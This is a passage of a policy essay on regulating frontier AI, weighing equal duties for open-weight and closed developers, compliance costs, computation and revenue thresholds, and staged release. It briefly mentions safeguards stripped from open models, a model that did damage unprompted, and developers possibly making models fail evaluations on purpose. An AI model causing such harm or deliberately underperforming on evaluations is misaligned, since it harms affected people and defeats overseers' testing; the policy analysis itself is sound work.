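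A better reply is that the objection confuses testing the safeguards with testing the model. Testers can remove the safeguards first, as Tse and colleagues recommend. If the model still gives an attacker little help, the developer can publish it. If it gives a lot, everybody learns this while there is still only one copy to control. Removable safeguards make testing before release more important, since the developer won't get another chance to withhold the model.

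The objection also applies only to deliberate misuse, and Muse Spark 1.1 did damage without anyone asking it to. A business that downloads an open model to write software has no reason to remove its safeguards and wants the model to stay within its intended limits. Testing the model as published would therefore still protect that business and others the model could harm.

### Whether anyone could enforce a ban

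A test has little force unless a model that fails it stays off the market. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who argues that people share published weights around the world within minutes, so an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. The White House framework doesn't include such a ban. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), it states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release.

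MacCarthy answers that most users depend on companies that a government can reach. They download a model's weights from a hosting site such as Hugging Face, or rent servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft to run it. A ban could require these companies to remove the model. It would then be left on the dark web, where ordinary businesses wouldn't go. He compares this with laws on guns and copyright, which governments enforce even though some people break them.

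Copyright is a closer comparison than guns, because files are much easier to copy. Copyright enforcement has made piracy less convenient but has not ended it. Whether a similar result would be good enough for AI models depends on the harm. If the worry is that thousands of businesses might run a model prone to breaking into other people's systems, removing it from the main hosts would prevent most of the damage. If a single group with the weights could cause a catastrophe, a ban that stops 95% of downloads offers little reassurance. Cloud companies can help enforce a ban on the largest models, which need many expensive chips, but a smaller model may run on a machine that its user owns. A single copy can be enough to keep a model available, as happened with VibeVoice after Microsoft withdrew it.

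A government can enforce rules much more easily before a model is published, when a single developer that can be located holds the only copy, provided that developer is within the government's reach. MacCarthy concedes that foreign developers are the real difficulty and wants the United States to cooperate with China, using access to the American market as leverage. Amodei likewise says testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might agree to limited cooperation on biological weapons out of self-interest.

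Until such an agreement exists, blocking an American model may achieve little if a Chinese one is just as capable. In *Responsibility follows control*, Buytaert (2026) would therefore block a release only under two conditions. The model would have to make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and blocking it would have to reduce the danger rather than just move access to another country. Buytaert, who founded the open-source project Drupal, firmly supports open weights, but he expects that a model will eventually meet the first condition. The second condition is sensible for a single decision, but if every government applied it, each could keep allowing dangerous releases because the others did.

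### A ban by another name

Open-weight developers have more reason to fear a uniform rule written with closed services in mind. If the law required every developer to monitor use and withdraw a faulty model, no open release could comply, even if the model were harmless. Lehane's own proposals have this problem. He wants developers to monitor their models for behaviour that departs from human intent. OpenAI can do this on its own servers, but he doesn't explain how the developer of an open model would do it on a customer's computer.

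Such a rule would have drawbacks for safety as well as for business. In a letter published by Microsoft (2026), supporters of open weights argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that dependence on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". By Buytaert's count, more than 230 companies and organizations signed the letter. In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Amodei's position defensible in principle but points out that it comes from a well-capitalised developer.

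Supporters of equal duties can answer much of this objection with a law that limits how much risk a release may add and lets developers choose how to stay within the limit, including by publishing a weaker model. The law is meant to block some open releases, but it doesn't ban openness as long as other open models pass. It could become a ban in practice at the frontier if keeping the weights private is the only way to bring the most capable models' risk under the limit.

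### The same what?

People who call for equal duties may mean the same paperwork, the same test or the same permitted risk. The three American state laws come closest to requiring the same paperwork. They treat open and closed models alike, but mostly require developers to publish documents and follow their own plans. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected in August 2026 that no law in force required a developer's precautions to be adequate. Two developers could file equally complete reports even if one's model was far more dangerous than the other's.

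MacCarthy uses both of the other meanings, asking for "the same rigorous testing procedures" for both Muse Spark models and for risks at "acceptable levels". These can conflict, because testing with the safeguards on makes an open model look safer than it is, while testing with them off exaggerates the danger of a closed one. In his statement, Amodei calls for tests of both kinds of model but doesn't say how much risk either may carry.

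The same limit on risk can lead to different decisions, as this invented example shows. Suppose a model can help people attack hospital networks, and a regulator allows each release to add at most 0.1 successful attacks a year, or one every ten years. A thousand people a year would try to use the model for such attacks. Each person who gets its full help has a 0.2% chance of succeeding in an attack that would otherwise have failed. The expected number of extra successful attacks a year is the number of people who try, times the share who get past the safeguards, times 0.2%.

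| Release | People trying | Share who get past safeguards | Added chance of success | Extra attacks a year | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closed, filters stop 99% | 1,000 | 1% | 0.2% | 0.02 | allow |
| Closed, filters stop 90% | 1,000 | 10% | 0.2% | 0.2 | refuse |
| Open, as trained | 1,000 | 100% | 0.2% | 2 | refuse |
| Open, retrained without hacking material | 1,000 | 100% | 0.01% | 0.1 | allow, barely |

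The regulator allows the closed release and refuses the open one, although the model and the limit are the same. It would also refuse a closed release with poor filters, and allow an open one if retraining made the model twenty times less useful to attackers. If an equally helpful model were already free to download, the release would add close to zero to attackers' chance of success, and the regulator would allow every version.

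The developer of a closed model can also limit the harm by withdrawing it. Suppose someone finds a trick that defeats the closed model's filters completely, and the developer takes a week to switch the model off. About 19 people would try an attack in that week, adding roughly 0.04 expected attacks and bringing the year's total to about 0.06, which is still within the limit. The open release, which can't be withdrawn, would go on adding two attacks a year for as long as people found the model useful.

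The signatories of the open-weights letter could object that the table leaves out defenders. If hospitals used the same weights to find and fix their weaknesses, the attackers' chance of success would fall. These fixes would have to prevent 95% of the extra attacks to bring the open release within the limit. That might be possible for some software flaws, which an engineer can fix in an afternoon, though hospitals are often slow to install fixes. It is much less likely for biology. Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while vaccines and other defences would take years even in the best case.

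A real regulator would have to guess most of these numbers, especially how many people would try. If only a hundred people tried, the open release would still exceed the limit, at 0.2 attacks a year. If ten thousand tried, the closed release would exceed it too.

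## The case for lighter duties on small developers

Much of the cost of checking whether a model is within a risk limit is the same for a small developer as for a large one. Suppose testing, auditing and paperwork cost $5 million a year. That is 0.1% of a $5 billion research budget but 10% of a $50 million one. The smaller developer might have to give up a dozen researchers to pay for it.

Advocates for startups argue that uniform duties would leave incumbents without smaller competitors. The trade group NetChoice (2026), in *NC Testimony opposing Illinois SB 315*, told legislators that small firms suffer "disproportionate harm from compliance burdens that large incumbents can more easily absorb". It added that investors put a lower value on a company whose compliance costs they can't predict. These were weak objections to the law Illinois went on to pass, because its audit duty starts at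 $500 million in revenue, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Fixed compliance costs are still harder for small firms to absorb, and how much that matters depends on how large the costs are.

### What compliance costs

Reporting is cheap. Under President Biden, the US Commerce Department proposed that developers of the most advanced models report to it every quarter. It expected this to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, which *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) works out as 333 hours each. At $148 an hour, Rinehart's rate for a security consultant, that is about $49,000. Industry groups said the department's figure was much too low. When Rinehart asked three chatbots to act as a compliance officer, they estimated 280 to 1,140 hours for the first year. At the same rate, even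 the highest estimate comes to less than $170,000.

Outside audits cost more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) describes four levels of audit and loosely estimates their costs. An auditor at the lowest level relies heavily on what the company says and might charge $300,000 to $600,000. At the second level, auditors spend months gathering their own evidence, for $1 million or more. The top two levels are meant to detect deliberate concealment and could cost several million dollars a year, but the third is barely possible today and the fourth isn't possible.

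Testing for dangerous capabilities is becoming more expensive. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), running a frontier model once through GAIA, a test for AI assistants, can cost $2,829. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that in hacking tests, recent models can make good use of 10 to 50 times the budget testers usually allow, so tests run on the usual budget now miss some of what a model can do. If costs rose in proportion, a $2,829 run would cost between $28,000 and $141,000, and a developer needs many runs. Ben Cottier estimated in a talk, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, that thorough and timely testing might cost millions of dollars a year.

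The oldest and most detailed estimate is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). It priced compliance with a strict draft of the Act, including five extra staff to test each model, an outside evaluation, documentation and a quality management system. The total was about €820,000 for a model trained with 10^24 operations and €1.4 million for one trained with 10^26. Over the same range, the investment needed to build the model rose from €61 million to €2 billion, so the cost of compliance fell from 1.34% of the investment to 0.07%.

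The Future Society, which wanted stricter rules, called these costs negligible. But its investment figures include buying chips, which many startups rent. Renting enough for 10^25 operations costs around $14 million, by the rough estimate used earlier for the legal thresholds. Compliance at about €1 million would add 7 or 8% to that computing bill, but a smaller share to total costs once salaries are included. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that complying with the Act could cost up to €400,000, or 17% of development costs, for some AI systems. If both figures describe the same systems, each system cost about €2.4 million to develop, far too little for a frontier model.

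| Duty | Estimated by | Cost | Share of a $5 billion budget | Share of a $50 million budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quarterly reports | US Commerce Department (hours) | $49,000 a year | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| Lowest-level audit | Brundage and colleagues | $300,000–$600,000 | about 0.01% | 0.6–1.2% |
| Second-level audit | Brundage and colleagues | $1 million or more | 0.02% or more | 2% or more |
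| All duties in the draft EU law, for a model of 10^25 operations | The Future Society | about €1 million | about 0.02% | about 2% |
| Worked example | – | $5 million a year | 0.1% | 10% |

For a developer with a $50 million budget, most of these duties cost closer to 1 or 2% of the budget than to 10%. The cost could realistically reach 10% if a law requires very extensive testing or the deepest audits. None of the estimates includes protecting the model weights from a serious thief, which may well cost more than the rest.

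A high computation threshold also exempts small developers automatically, because they can't afford the training run, as Toner and Fist point out in their summary of expert workshops held in 2023. At the American threshold, $5 million is less than 4% of what the developer has spent on computation, but at the European one it is 36%. The economic case for relief is therefore much stronger in Europe than in the United States.

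### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball, who later became a White House adviser, and Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, have a different reason for sparing small firms. They favor entity-based regulation, in which features of the company trigger the rules. Duties would begin when a company spends a great deal on AI, whatever models it has trained.

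One argument for lighter duties on small developers is that, for now, a law should mainly help the government and the public learn which properties make a model dangerous and how to measure them, because people still disagree about both. A law that applies only to models with dangerous properties requires those answers in advance. It also gives developers a reason not to look for such properties, because finding one would bring them under the law.

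They think training computation is no better as a trigger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. O1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming, yet training it almost certainly took fewer than the 10^26 operations that California's vetoed bill would have required to cover a model. Computation is also hard to define. Legislators have to decide whether to count computation used to generate artificial training data, or a run that failed halfway and started again, and developers can use any ambiguity to stay under the threshold.

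Ball and Ramakrishnan add that some dangers don't come from any single model. A company might guard a new training method so badly that a foreign government steals it. Or it might own two models that are fairly safe alone but dangerous together, such as a powerful agent that knows nothing about biological weapons and a weak model trained on secret biological data. Rules about how people use AI wouldn't help much either, because a business that uses a model can rarely detect a tendency to deceive that arose in training. Such rules also burden far more people than rules for developers do.

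The remaining option is to regulate the company. The case for this proposal rests on a comparison with banking, where a failure in a bank's own procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug, by contrast, rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory because of something its maker does. The proposal's sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. These companies might have to disclose major new capabilities at regular intervals, so nobody would need to decide when an altered model counts as a new one. Startups would be exempt, and a regulator with few experts could concentrate on the five to ten American firms at the frontier.

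This argument is persuasive for duties that concern the whole company, such as protecting secrets or controlling how staff use unreleased models. It gives much less reason to think that a small company with a dangerous model can safely go without rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, their approach would still be necessary but might not be enough, and they say they have no "very good answer" for the remaining models. This was largely a worry about the future in July 2025, but it became a practical one a year later with the jump in hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

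Bommasani and colleagues had warned against general thresholds of company size a few weeks before. They cited DeepSeek, a small Chinese firm whose models had great influence. They also noted that even OpenAI and Anthropic could look small by number of employees, while a size test might catch a huge company in another industry that was only trying AI out. Counting only spending on AI research avoids the last problem, but it could still miss another small, influential developer like DeepSeek.

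### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the officials who are supposed to regulate it. In the AI debate, people also use the term when a large company supports rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

Many critics suspect the largest developers of this. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported on December 2 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked for strict limits on the same day. Amodei's plan included mandatory risk assessments, audits, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next one. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan regulatory capture, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026). *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), in the conservative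 *National Review*, described a chilly reception outside Anthropic. On the left, Noah thinks President Trump is foolish to reject regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it (*There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, 2026).

*Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), an opinion column in The Alpena News, gives a historical example. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to decide who could run an airline between American states, approved no new trunk carriers (major long-distance airlines) for 40 years.

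The example is a good one, but the board kept newcomers out mainly by refusing them permission to fly, not through the cost of paperwork. Among the current proposals, the closest equivalent is the licence that Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require before release. A startup probably has more to fear from a licensing office on good terms with the incumbents than from a duty to publish reports.

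The charge is weakest against duties that begin at $500 million in revenue, because these raise incumbents' costs without affecting small rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois audit law, while NetChoice and two other technology groups opposed it, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work*. A company approaching $500 million in revenue faces new duties just as it becomes a serious competitor, but a cost of $5 million would be only 1% of its revenue and is unlikely to stop it from competing.

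Amodei's waiting period would give rivals time to catch up if it applied only to the strongest models, but it would help the leaders keep their places if it applied to everybody. Suspicion of self-interest is more reasonable where a rule could remove a cheap open-weight competitor, since a company that sells access to its models gains from that whether or not the rule also makes people safer.

### What revenue, spending and computation miss

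Revenue is a poor guide to danger because it mostly comes after a model goes on sale, and a model can do harm before then if somebody steals it or the developer's own staff use it carelessly. Safe Superintelligence has raised more than $3 billion, enough for about 20 training runs at the American threshold. Outsiders don't know what it has trained, and a law that exempts companies without revenue gives them no way to find out.

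According to an analysis of SB 53 for a California Assembly committee, another reason for the bill's revenue test, then set at $100 million, was to avoid overburdening smaller startups. Bommasani and colleagues advise policymakers to match the threshold to the aim. By that standard, revenue is a sensible threshold for protecting startups but not for identifying dangerous models.

Research spending is a better measure, since it would cover Safe Superintelligence once the company had spent enough. Both research spending and training computation fail as measures when a developer reaches a high capability cheaply.

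One cheap way to build a model is to distill it from a stronger one. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that reusing an existing model can save up to about nine-tenths of the computation. A model that would have needed 10^26 operations from scratch might then need 10^25, at a cost of perhaps $14 million. It would fall below the American computation threshold and probably every spending test too. They suggest that regulators treat such a model as if it had used up to ten times the computation. That is fair in principle, but the regulator would first have to find out that the developer had used distillation.

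Heavy fine-tuning causes a similar problem. Suppose a startup downloads a model that took 10^26 operations to train and trains it for another 10^25 on hacking exercises. The startup has used only a tenth as much computation as the original training, and Europe's guidelines would not treat it as a new provider until it had used about a third as much. Pistillo and Villalobos want fine-tuning to count once it exceeds 15% of the original computation, because they found a significant improvement in performance, of about 2%, at roughly that point. That threshold would also miss this startup, and it would work less well for specialized abilities, which can improve a great deal while general performance hardly changes.

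Regulating everyone who modifies a model would cover individuals as well as large corporations. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) warn that modifiers are too numerous and varied for one set of rules, and that many don't know enough about the original model to judge what they have changed. The three would start with duties on the original developer, then add narrow ones for modifiers who could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. A startup that spends $14 million on hacking exercises seems a good candidate for these narrow duties.

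Users can also make up for less training by giving a model longer to work on each answer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation per answer can replace about a hundredfold increase in training. On some tasks, then, a model well below a legal threshold could match one at the threshold if its user paid for enough computation.

### The same capability for less

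Even a developer that copies nobody needs less computation each year to reach the same capability, because training methods improve. Suppose the computation needed falls threefold a year. A model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two, when training it would cost about $16 million instead of $140 million at unchanged chip prices. The American thresholds would stop covering it almost at once, and the European one would stop about five weeks after the second year ended.

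The threefold rate is only an assumption. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of running a model at a given level of benchmark performance has been falling five- to tenfold a year. That price also falls when chips get cheaper or sellers accept lower profits, so the computation needed for training may well fall more slowly. If training computation fell as fast, the thresholds would fail much sooner.

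| Yearly fall in computation needed | After one year | After two years | Time until it falls below 10^25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2 years 1 month |
| 5-fold | 2 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^24 | 1 year 5 months |
| 10-fold | 10^25 | 10^24 | 1 year |

*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of a frontier training run has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020. If a frontier run costs $300 million today, at that rate a frontier run in two years would cost about $3.7 billion. But if the cost of reaching a given capability falls threefold a year, matching today's frontier would by then cost about $33 million. Small firms are losing any chance of leading the field, but the abilities that worry people today are coming within their budgets.

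Some developers much smaller than the American incumbents are already close behind them. CAISI estimates that Z.ai was about six months behind OpenAI in June 2026, and Moonshot competes with Anthropic on some programming tests. Neither company is a twenty-person startup, and a firm with a $50 million budget probably lags further behind. Still, Brundage and colleagues call a model "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the best, so Z.ai qualifies as a frontier developer despite its size. If a law exempted every developer of that size, an exempt company might gain a dangerous ability only about six months after a regulated one did.

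### Other triggers and shared tests

People often propose thresholds that change over time, but they disagree about whether the thresholds should rise or fall. Toner and Fist distinguish two meanings of "frontier AI", which can refer to models that go beyond anything seen before or to models above some level of risk. If a law is meant to help the government learn about unfamiliar models, its computation threshold should rise as the field advances, releasing older capabilities from scrutiny. If it is meant to keep a known dangerous ability from attackers, the threshold should fall, because the ability stays dangerous as it takes less computation to build. A single threshold can't serve both aims, and the FRONTIER Act, which lets officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, suits only the first. Bommasani and colleagues would go further and let officials replace the metric altogether.

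A capability trigger fits the second aim best, since it tracks the danger directly. Its main weakness is that test results arrive after most of the training is over, too late to decide whether the developer should have been protecting the weights all along. Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection that developers would avoid looking for dangerous abilities is easier to answer, because the law can require them to look. Bommasani and colleagues suggest using computation, if at all, as a cheap first filter. Every developer above a fairly low computation threshold, including those building on someone else's model, could then run a standard set of tests, and only those with worrying results would owe the expensive duties. UK AISI's finding complicates this, because a test cheap enough for everyone may miss dangerous abilities.

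A spending test remains useful for duties that apply to the whole company. It is simple, and companies know in advance whether they will meet it. Firms may split themselves up to stay under the threshold, much as people split bank transactions to avoid the $10,000 level at which American banks must report them, an example Toner and Fist give. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that such splitting would be obvious among so few firms. The test should not also require revenue, as the FRONTIER Act's does, because that exempts Safe Superintelligence.

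Sharing the cost of testing answers the fixed-cost argument most directly, without lowering the standard. Brundage and colleagues list several ways to pay for audits, including industry-wide levies and a pool run by the regulator, though they don't recommend one. If five companies each paid 0.02% of a $5 billion research budget, a levy would raise $5 million a year, enough for about ten audits at the lowest level. It would also help with a conflict of interest, since an auditor who depends on a company for the next contract may be reluctant to fail it.

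Money won't immediately produce the testers, though. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people specialize in this work full-time. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers now get days with a new model, down from weeks. They can't examine every model and already choose partly by expected risk, so a small firm with an unremarkable model would be near the back of the queue. That is sensible for safety, but a startup with a few months' cash could fail while it waited. The law could let a firm release its model if nobody had tested it within, say, 30 days. This would be tolerable for a closed model but much riskier for one whose weights the firm planned to publish.

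## The case that duties should follow control over the model

Some writers argue that a developer should answer for what it can know and control, whatever its size. Hardly anyone disputes this principle, but people draw opposite conclusions from it about open-weight developers. An open-weight developer controls the training, the tests and the decision to publish, but almost nothing once the weights are published. Those who focus on the period after release want its duties to be lighter than a closed developer's, with other people taking over. Those who focus on the decision to publish want heavier duties, because that decision is the developer's last chance to prevent harm.

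### Lighter duties after release

Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, argues that duties should reflect an actor's "actual knowledge and control". His clearest example, from outside AI, is a law California passed in 2025 requiring operating system providers to ask users their age when they set up an account and to pass an age range on to apps. Apple and Microsoft can do this because they run user accounts, but the volunteers who maintain a version of Linux may not have any. After they complained, legislators excluded anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that lets people copy, redistribute and modify it. Slater thinks this preserved the law's purpose, since the duty still falls on companies that can carry it out. He objects to making open developers police what strangers do with their work, but he doesn't want them exempt from every duty.

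Buytaert's *Responsibility follows control* gives the most complete division of duties for AI. The developer would be responsible for testing and for the decision to release. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face would be responsible for showing where a file came from and whether anyone had altered it. Companies that build products on the model would decide what data and tools it can reach, which actions need a person's approval and what to log. Users would be responsible for deliberate misuse. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) extends the list beyond the AI industry, to banks that block suspicious payments and firms that sell fertilizer or synthetic biology services.

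There is also a practical argument for this. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) holds that firms that provide access to models are often best placed to detect and stop abuse. A cloud company that runs an open model for thousands of customers can see their requests, but the original developer can't.

The industry letter of July 2026 relies on the same loss of control. Its first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, and Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Anthropic did not sign. The signatories concede in the letter, published as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. They conclude that the government should not prohibit open weights,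 and they want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". But they don't say who should take over the duties that the developer can no longer perform. Obvious candidates would be Hugging Face, Amazon and Together AI, which all signed the letter and host or run open models for others.

A worse problem is that there may be nobody responsible downstream. A law can require a software company to log what its AI agent does, but a criminal who downloads the weights and runs them on a private machine modifies, hosts and deploys the model alone. A new duty on deployers then adds nothing to the criminal law, and the remaining protection has to come from outside the AI industry, such as from hospitals that have patched their software. This division of duties therefore works much better against careless businesses than against determined attackers.

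### The argument from marginal risk

Supporters of open weights often reply that attackers have other tools anyway, so the right question is how much a release adds. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out this argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They ask anyone who claims that open models are dangerous to go through six steps:

1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
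2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Show what open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily defenders could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

When they applied these steps to research on misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, they found that most of it had too little evidence to show how much open models added to the risk. For example, showing that a model can explain how to grow a pathogen proves little if a library book has the same explanation.

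The method still seems right, but the finding is out of date. As recently as August 2025, AI Frontiers published the view that even the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages". By April 2026, Anthropic had reported that its Mythos Preview model found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser, and wrote working exploits for them without human guidance.

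In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines describes how it applied a test of marginal risk to its own open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company ran its own tests, gave four outside organizations early access, and fine-tuned versions that would comply with harmful requests. It concluded that neither model was likely to add material risk beyond that of open-weight models already available. It also says neither is among the most capable models, which made the test easier to pass.

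The result depends on which models are compared. Thinking Machines compared its models mainly with other open ones. Buytaert would also include closed models. Closed developers can screen out attackers, so including their models loosens the test in the same way as Moonshot's standard for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Small additions also accumulate. If each new release may be up to 5% more useful to attackers than the best model already available, ten releases can make attackers' tools 63% more useful (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63), even though every developer complied. A regulator could prevent this by fixing the baseline for several years or by capping the total increase. A fixed baseline would eventually block models that added nothing to what was already public, so a cap is probably better, though harder to administer.

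### Heavier duties before release

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, also start from the developer's loss of control over an open model. They want developers to demonstrate safety before releasing a model openly, and they doubt that licence terms can replace control. Meta's licence forbade military use of its Llama models, yet people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes. Well-meaning users can also accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they fine-tune it, and standard tests may not detect the change.

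They propose several levels of access, which differ in how much control the developer keeps:

| Form of release | Who holds the weights | What the developer can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open download | anyone | almost nothing |
| Verified access | approved researchers | refuse applicants and set security rules |
| Sandbox (a controlled environment for experiments) | the developer or a host | watch the work and stop it |
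| No open release | the developer | monitor, correct or withdraw the model |

Özcan and colleagues expect open download to remain suitable for most models. The middle two levels are for models that exceed a safety threshold but would clearly benefit science. The idea of verified access comes from medical databases such as the UK Biobank, which gives data only to approved researchers. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any of the first three levels, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

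Verified access is the weak point because the weights can leak once researchers have them. Meta tried it in February 2023, giving the weights of the first LLaMA model to researchers who applied, and about a week later somebody posted them online. A sandbox is safer because researchers never hold the weights, but they have to trust the host to keep their experiments private and to let them continue.

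Thinking Machines proposes a similar progression over time. A developer first gives a few users access through its own servers, then opens this to the public under monitoring, and publishes the weights only if the evidence supports it. The early access goes to defenders, so they have time to fix weaknesses before attackers have the model. The developer can also let customers fine-tune the model on its servers, which gives them much of the benefit of open weights but lets the developer cut them off. Neither proposal yet specifies exactly when a developer may publish, because Thinking Machines says it hasn't yet settled what evidence should move a model from one stage to the next, and Özcan and colleagues leave the thresholds to government AI safety institutes.

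A hypothetical example shows why it can be worth delaying a release that cannot be reversed. Suppose open use of a model provides 10 units of benefit a year, and access through the developer's servers would provide 6. Keeping the weights private for a year then gives up 4 units. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance the model has a hidden danger that would do 200 units of harm if its weights were public, and that a year of monitored use would reveal it. Waiting prevents 10 units of harm on average, which outweighs the 4 units of lost benefit. If the developer could withdraw the weights as soon as a problem appeared, it could avoid most of that harm without waiting. Two releases that look equally safe can therefore require different amounts of testing if only one can be withdrawn.

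### An excuse or a choice

The two camps disagree about whether giving up control excuses a developer or is a choice it must answer for. Buytaert notes that in many American states a bar can be liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who then hurts someone. He uses this comparison to show that responsibility has several layers. It also supports heavier duties before release, because the bar is held responsible for what its staff could see when they poured the drink, even though it has no control over how the customer drives.

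By the same reasoning, "we couldn't have stopped it" is a good excuse if nobody could have foreseen the harm at release, but a poor one if ordinary testing would have revealed it, because the developer deliberately gave up control.

Supporters of open weights argue more persuasively that a model is valuable because its developer gives up control. Slater notes that the original developer of open-source software can't take it away from people who have built on it. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June, every customer lost it at once, and no government order could have done that to someone with a downloaded model. The guest essay in AI Frontiers warns of "digital feudalism", in which businesses and public agencies rent essential tools from a few companies. By its count, people have made more than 140,000 modified versions of Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen without needing permission.

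Staged release addresses part of this, since most models would still become open and the rest would be available in some form. But however the release is staged, a developer that can cut off an attacker can also cut off a customer. A developer that sells access also profits from deciding that its model is too dangerous to publish, which is a good reason to have someone else make that decision.

Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a trade to increase both openness and testing. The leading American laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust law so they can cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation of their models. The institute would give this protection, a "safe harbor", to laboratories that agree to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model passes an independent risk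 evaluation. The safe harbor would not cover claims over harm that a model causes. But a company that prefers to sell access might not mind if its model failed the evaluation, so evaluators would have to watch for models made to fail as well as for hidden dangers.

The institute is most concerned about China, whose laboratories it calls the global default for open-weight AI. Just Security published a similar argument that stopping American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would steer the rest of the world towards Chinese models. Events in June support this. The day after the order against Fable 5, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence, and a day later the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Qwen, according to Lawfare.

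This argument is weaker than it looks. If a Chinese model of the same ability is free to download, holding back an American one prevents little harm, but users also lose little, because they can use the Chinese model. The remaining loss is mostly national, because more companies depend on developers subject to Beijing's laws, whose models independent testers have found easier to hijack. If the American model is ahead of everything people can download, holding it back might give defenders several months, going by CAISI's estimate of how far Z.ai lags behind OpenAI. That is long enough to fix a lot of software, though not to develop and distribute a vaccine.

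The two camps are closer in practice than their rhetoric suggests. Buytaert assigns testing to developers, and the AI Frontiers essay would accept a law requiring outside evaluation before release, with the results going to government. They disagree about what to do when the tests are inconclusive. The essay would permit a release unless there is confident evidence of unacceptable risk, while Özcan and colleagues would permit it only on credible evidence that the developer can manage the risk. The essay's default seems right for a model well behind what people can already download, because a mistake changes little. But nobody can correct a mistaken release, so the stricter default seems right for a model clearly ahead in a dangerous ability.

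### Europe's open-source stewards

Lawmakers have faced a similar problem with ordinary software. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires manufacturers of software and connected devices to design them securely and fix vulnerabilities. It exempts open-source software that its makers don't monetize, but it counts a broad range of activities as monetizing, including charging more than cost for technical support and giving software away to attract customers to a paid platform.

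The act has a separate category for "open-source software stewards". *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act* (Rybczynska, 2025) describes them as organizations, such as foundations, that support open-source projects without directly selling them. A steward must have a documented security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report certain vulnerabilities and incidents to the extent that it is involved in the work, but regulators can't fine it. A manufacturer that builds free code into a product must check that code itself, so the heavier duty falls on the company that sells the product. The law firm BCLP notes that some provisions apply from September 2026 and the rest from December 2027, so there is little experience of how this works.

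The act sensibly requires each organization to do only what it can. Its requirements also depend on what an organization does rather than whether it calls its work open. By that standard, few large model developers resemble stewards. Z.ai and Amazon publish models as part of their business, while the makers of Apertus are much closer to a foundation.

The comparison with model weights fails in other ways. Insecure software often harms the people who use it, so they will install a repair. The user of a dangerous model may be the attacker, who doesn't want it repaired. A foundation may also support code that thousands of volunteers wrote, while one company usually decides how to train a model and whether to publish it. *Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) criticizes the software analogy more generally. It divides an AI system into components such as computing power,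 data, code and weights, which different people control and which can each be more or less open. Finally, whether a developer makes money is a poor guide to how dangerous its model is, since a university could give away a model capable of designing a pathogen.

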